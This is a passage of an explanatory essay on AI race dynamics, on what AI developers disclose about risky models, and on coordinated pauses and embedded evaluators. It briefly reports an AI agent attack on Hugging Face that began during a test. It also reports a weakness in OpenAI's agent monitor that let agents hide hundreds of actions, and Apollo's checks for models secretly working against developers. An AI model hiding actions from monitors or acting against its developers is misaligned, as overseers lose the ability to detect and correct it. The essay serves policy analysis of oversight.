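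The large program came two years later, after a British committee known as MAUD concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready during the war. Its findings reached Roosevelt that October, and the United States went on to spend about $2 billion. Fear of Germany already existed in 1939. The main change by 1941 was the evidence that a bomb would work, though the war was also going badly for Britain. This suggests that proof of an AI capability is more likely than a warning about it to start a race.

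The race to build an atomic bomb also continued after the reason for it was gone. By 1942, the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and in late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then, but almost everyone else stayed. The missile gap ended similarly, as the United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead.

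Secrecy didn't prevent the next race either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

A working atomic bomb threatened the enemy far more than its owner, so Roosevelt had no reason to slow down for fear of his own weapon. Governments have more reason for restraint with AI, because a system that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. But a government that thinks only about AI's use in hacking or weapons will see it much as Roosevelt saw the bomb.

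### Asilomar

Biologists reacted very differently to a danger from their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

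About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They ended most of the seven-month pause and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. The precautions for riskier experiments included using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The group advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976.

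This is close to what Amodei wants, which is a short delay followed by progress only as fast as safety allows. But the biologists had an easier job. Most of them worked at universities on public grants, which an agency could withdraw. Nobody yet sold a product made with the technique, and Genentech, the first company to build a business on it, wasn't founded until 1976. The biologists also had a safety method they could adopt fairly quickly, whereas nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. Seven months is also longer than many estimates of a frontier developer's lead.

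Asilomar got scientists who competed for credit to accept limits on their research, but its organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly building a huge biological weapons program that would use the new genetics. That work continued after a treaty banning such weapons came into force the month after the conference. Many people in the program believed the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969.

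## What to publish, when, and to whom

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it also published its estimate of how long other companies would need to catch up. Omitting the estimate would have told rivals a little less while leaving the warning to owners of vulnerable computers just as clear. Anyone who publishes a risk report makes several such choices, and most of them affect both the warning that something is dangerous and the message to competitors that it is possible and a rival already has it.

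| Choice | Effect on the message of danger | Effect on the message of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Include technical detail | Stronger, because outsiders can check it | Much stronger, because it may show how to copy the result |
| Name the developer | Stronger, because customers and regulators can act | Stronger, because it shows who is ahead |
| Report results without safeguards | Shows the harm possible if safeguards fail | Stronger, because it shows the model's full ability |
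| Report results with safeguards | Shows whether the product is safe to use | Weaker |
| Tell governments and affected firms first | Stronger for those who can prepare, later for the public | Weaker at first, unless the news leaks |
| Wait before publishing | Weaker, because nobody else can respond yet | Weaker if rivals catch up in the meantime |

Developers don't always control these choices. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own models.

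Whether to name the developer is especially hard to judge. Customers can't avoid a careless company if they don't know which one it is. But if the company is named, its rivals can treat the accident as proof that they are more careful and should build advanced AI first.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." Several of the types he listed apply to risk reports:

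- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled developer needs. Proof that something is possible can be enough.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known dangers is the most potent.
- A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor gains strength from the information.

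Removing technical details from a report therefore reduces the data hazard but may leave the other three.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, applied similar thinking to dangerous-capability tests. The researchers, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed four hazards of running these tests and publishing the results:

1. Tests can spread dangerous capabilities. Results may encourage investment in new weapons, and other people can train models on the test questions or copy the techniques that brought out an ability.
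2. Results can increase competitive pressure.
3. Developers may train models to pass the tests without making them safer.
4. A test can itself cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face, three years later, began during one.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that results shared before a release could alert rivals to a coming product, and that the rivals might then rush their own. Dangerous abilities also tend to accompany general ability, so a company could learn from a rival's results that it was behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues gave no example of this happening. They cited Emery-Xu and colleagues, in whose model public knowledge of capabilities is riskier only in races where a small lead matters a lot.

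One proposal is for developers to tell one another promptly about unexpected alignment problems, describing the model's training only roughly. They would report a dangerous capability only if it passed a high threshold, and would hold back further details until the model's release. This is meant to let rivals learn how a system misbehaves without learning how capable it is. That is harder with agents, because some misbehavior takes skill, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and reporting it also reveals what the system can do.

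### Results with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters. Testing a model without these safeguards measures what a thief or a determined hacker could get from it, while testing it with them measures whether they work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that most companies reported only one kind of test, and argued that they should report both.

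To show why, they asked four models chemistry questions too harmless to set off the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
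| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column alone makes GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous. A reader who saw only the second would think o1 was about as safe as Gemini, although o1 would be more useful to someone who got past its safeguards. These models are now old. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so the scores on harmless questions are a substitute for a real test of dangerous ability.

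A rival learns more from a model's test results without safeguards than from its results with them. Bowen and colleagues would prefer that companies publish full scores, but at a minimum they want a company to say whether its model crossed a danger threshold fixed in advance. They would also give government testers the version without safeguards. A developer that did both, and published full results only for the safeguarded version, could warn the public while telling competitors fairly little.

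### How secrecy undermines a slowdown

The best argument for openness comes from an extension of the model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which each firm keeps its new AI models hidden for a fixed lag *L* before releasing them.

Suppose both firms are pacing at the speed of safety, *g*, and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival notices nothing for a time *L*, and only then starts racing. By that time the cheater has a lead of

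*L* × (1 − *g*)

The rival can't close this gap because both firms are now working at the same top speed. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. Such a lead weakens the threat of retaliation that keeps both firms pacing.

With the numbers from the earlier example (*r* = 0.25, *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5), Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest lag at which the firms can still keep pacing:

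| Hazard rate while racing | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.105 | About 4 months |
| 0.11 | About 8 months |
| 0.12 | About 17 months |
| 0.15 | About 4 years |
| 0.20 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. For example, pacing fails if both firms think the hazard is 0.11 and each learns about the other's new models a year late. It could work if they told each other about new models within eight months, or if a risk report persuaded both that the hazard is 0.12.

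The extension probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But the model behind the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, and companies also use unreleased models to speed up their research.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since close rivals in their model take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond if another cheats. Openness helps companies that have already agreed to hold back, because they can catch anyone who breaks the agreement. If nobody is holding back, the main effect of openness is that the company in second place learns how far behind it is.

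A developer may also be slow to discover what its own model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that tests give only a lower limit, the most dangerous thing that testers managed to get a model to do. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that tests miss a model that has passed a danger threshold is

exp(−*k·d*)

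where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is, and *k* is how thoroughly the tests cover that range. If both are 1, the tests miss it 37% of the time. With half as much coverage, they miss it 61% of the time. Bova and his coauthors name competition between developers as one cause of poor testing, so a race can delay disclosure even at an honest company.

### The case for withholding

Sometimes the most dangerous information in a report is simply that something is possible. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Redacting details cannot protect such a secret once the result is public.

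Delaying publication is most useful when someone can use the time to reduce the danger. If a model finds flaws in software, it makes sense to tell the firms that make the software first, so they can fix the flaws before attackers hear about them. But if a report is about loss of control, the people who most need to know are other AI developers, who are also the reporting developer's competitors.

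Bostrom warns that secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Flyorov drew that conclusion when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing its test results would give rivals a similar clue.

A fixed schedule avoids this, because the timing of a report then reveals nothing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal for federal rules would require a risk report at least every six months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the proposal, Anthropic asks developers to publish a summary of their test results, which reveals less than the tests themselves.

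Bostrom also argues that leaks can be a reason to go slowly. A country with a large military lead may be able to keep only about one generation of weapons secret. If so, inventing new generations faster doesn't lengthen its lead and only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. The same could be true of an AI developer whose rivals always catch up within months.

Outside checkers might be able to vouch for a company without revealing its methods. To prove that it released the same model that evaluators tested, a company can calculate a hash of each version, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. A cloud provider can then confirm that the two hashes match without learning how the company trained the model. Alaga and Schuett suggest this in *Coordinated pausing*, along with comparing the two models' answers to a secret set of questions. The version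 of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released.

A matching hash shows only that two models are the same. To confirm that a company is developing AI slowly enough, a checker needs a numerical limit to compare its pace with, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed one.

### Pausing when a test fails

Alaga and Schuett, of the research organization GovAI, wrote in 2023 about what should happen when a test does find something dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

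1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, studies the capability and adds precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

During a pause, companies would also restrict similar models they had already released and would not publish related research. The third step matters most for competition, because a rival still learns that the capability exists but has promised in advance not to pursue it.

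| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing | Nobody, apart from public pressure |
| Contract between developers | The developer | The other developers, through penalties |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they consider a shared auditor the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. Because one company's failure stops everyone, each company has a reason to share safety research with the others. But each also has a reason not to look too hard for failures, so Alaga and Schuett prefer outside testers.

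The scheme is easy to abuse. A leading developer could fail a test on purpose to make its competitors pause, and a company that was behind could do the same to gain time. A developer could also break its contract and pay the penalty if a new model were profitable enough. Even a pause called in good faith might end with a sudden jump in capability, if researchers used the time to improve their methods on small models.

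Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies reduce their risk of breaking American or European competition law by each signing separately with the same auditor, so that competitors never deal with each other directly. The companies would still be holding back their products together, however, and Alaga and Schuett say they aren't antitrust experts.

They also left open the two hardest definitions, which are how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. They answered worries about China by saying that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models, but Z.ai's progress in 2026 has made that hard to believe.

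In one survey, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026, when it held back a model that had done poorly in safety tests. Its rivals had not agreed to pause too, and they went on releasing models.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September, Amodei and then Altman promised embedded evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

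Fudenberg and Koh mention such evaluators as a way to shorten the lag in their model. An evaluator who sees a company speeding up can tell its rivals before the company has built much of a lead, without revealing how the company did it. The evaluator must be able to see enough and be free to speak.

Evaluators had less freedom before the promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that nobody had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

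In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI got 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't reveal what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

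Anthropic offered much better terms in October. It gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

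These terms nearly provide trust without revealing methods, but readers still have to rely on METR when the best evidence is secret, as in its study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

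OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
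- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access is "nothing like employee level." They can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the original idea.

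The four projects also don't measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving, so they would do little to expose a company that was secretly speeding up. The perplexity figures OpenAI published later are more useful for that, although they are the company's own numbers.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

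Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another weak point. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* says companies give it access and let it use their models for free. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays and already ran a joint business with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, a role METR could probably fill but Accenture could not. The proposal would also have evaluators assigned so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient.

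CNA mentions that companies worry evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may know more about how the two compare than either company does. That knowledge would let METR assure each company that the other was really slowing down, but it would also make a leak from METR unusually valuable to a rival.
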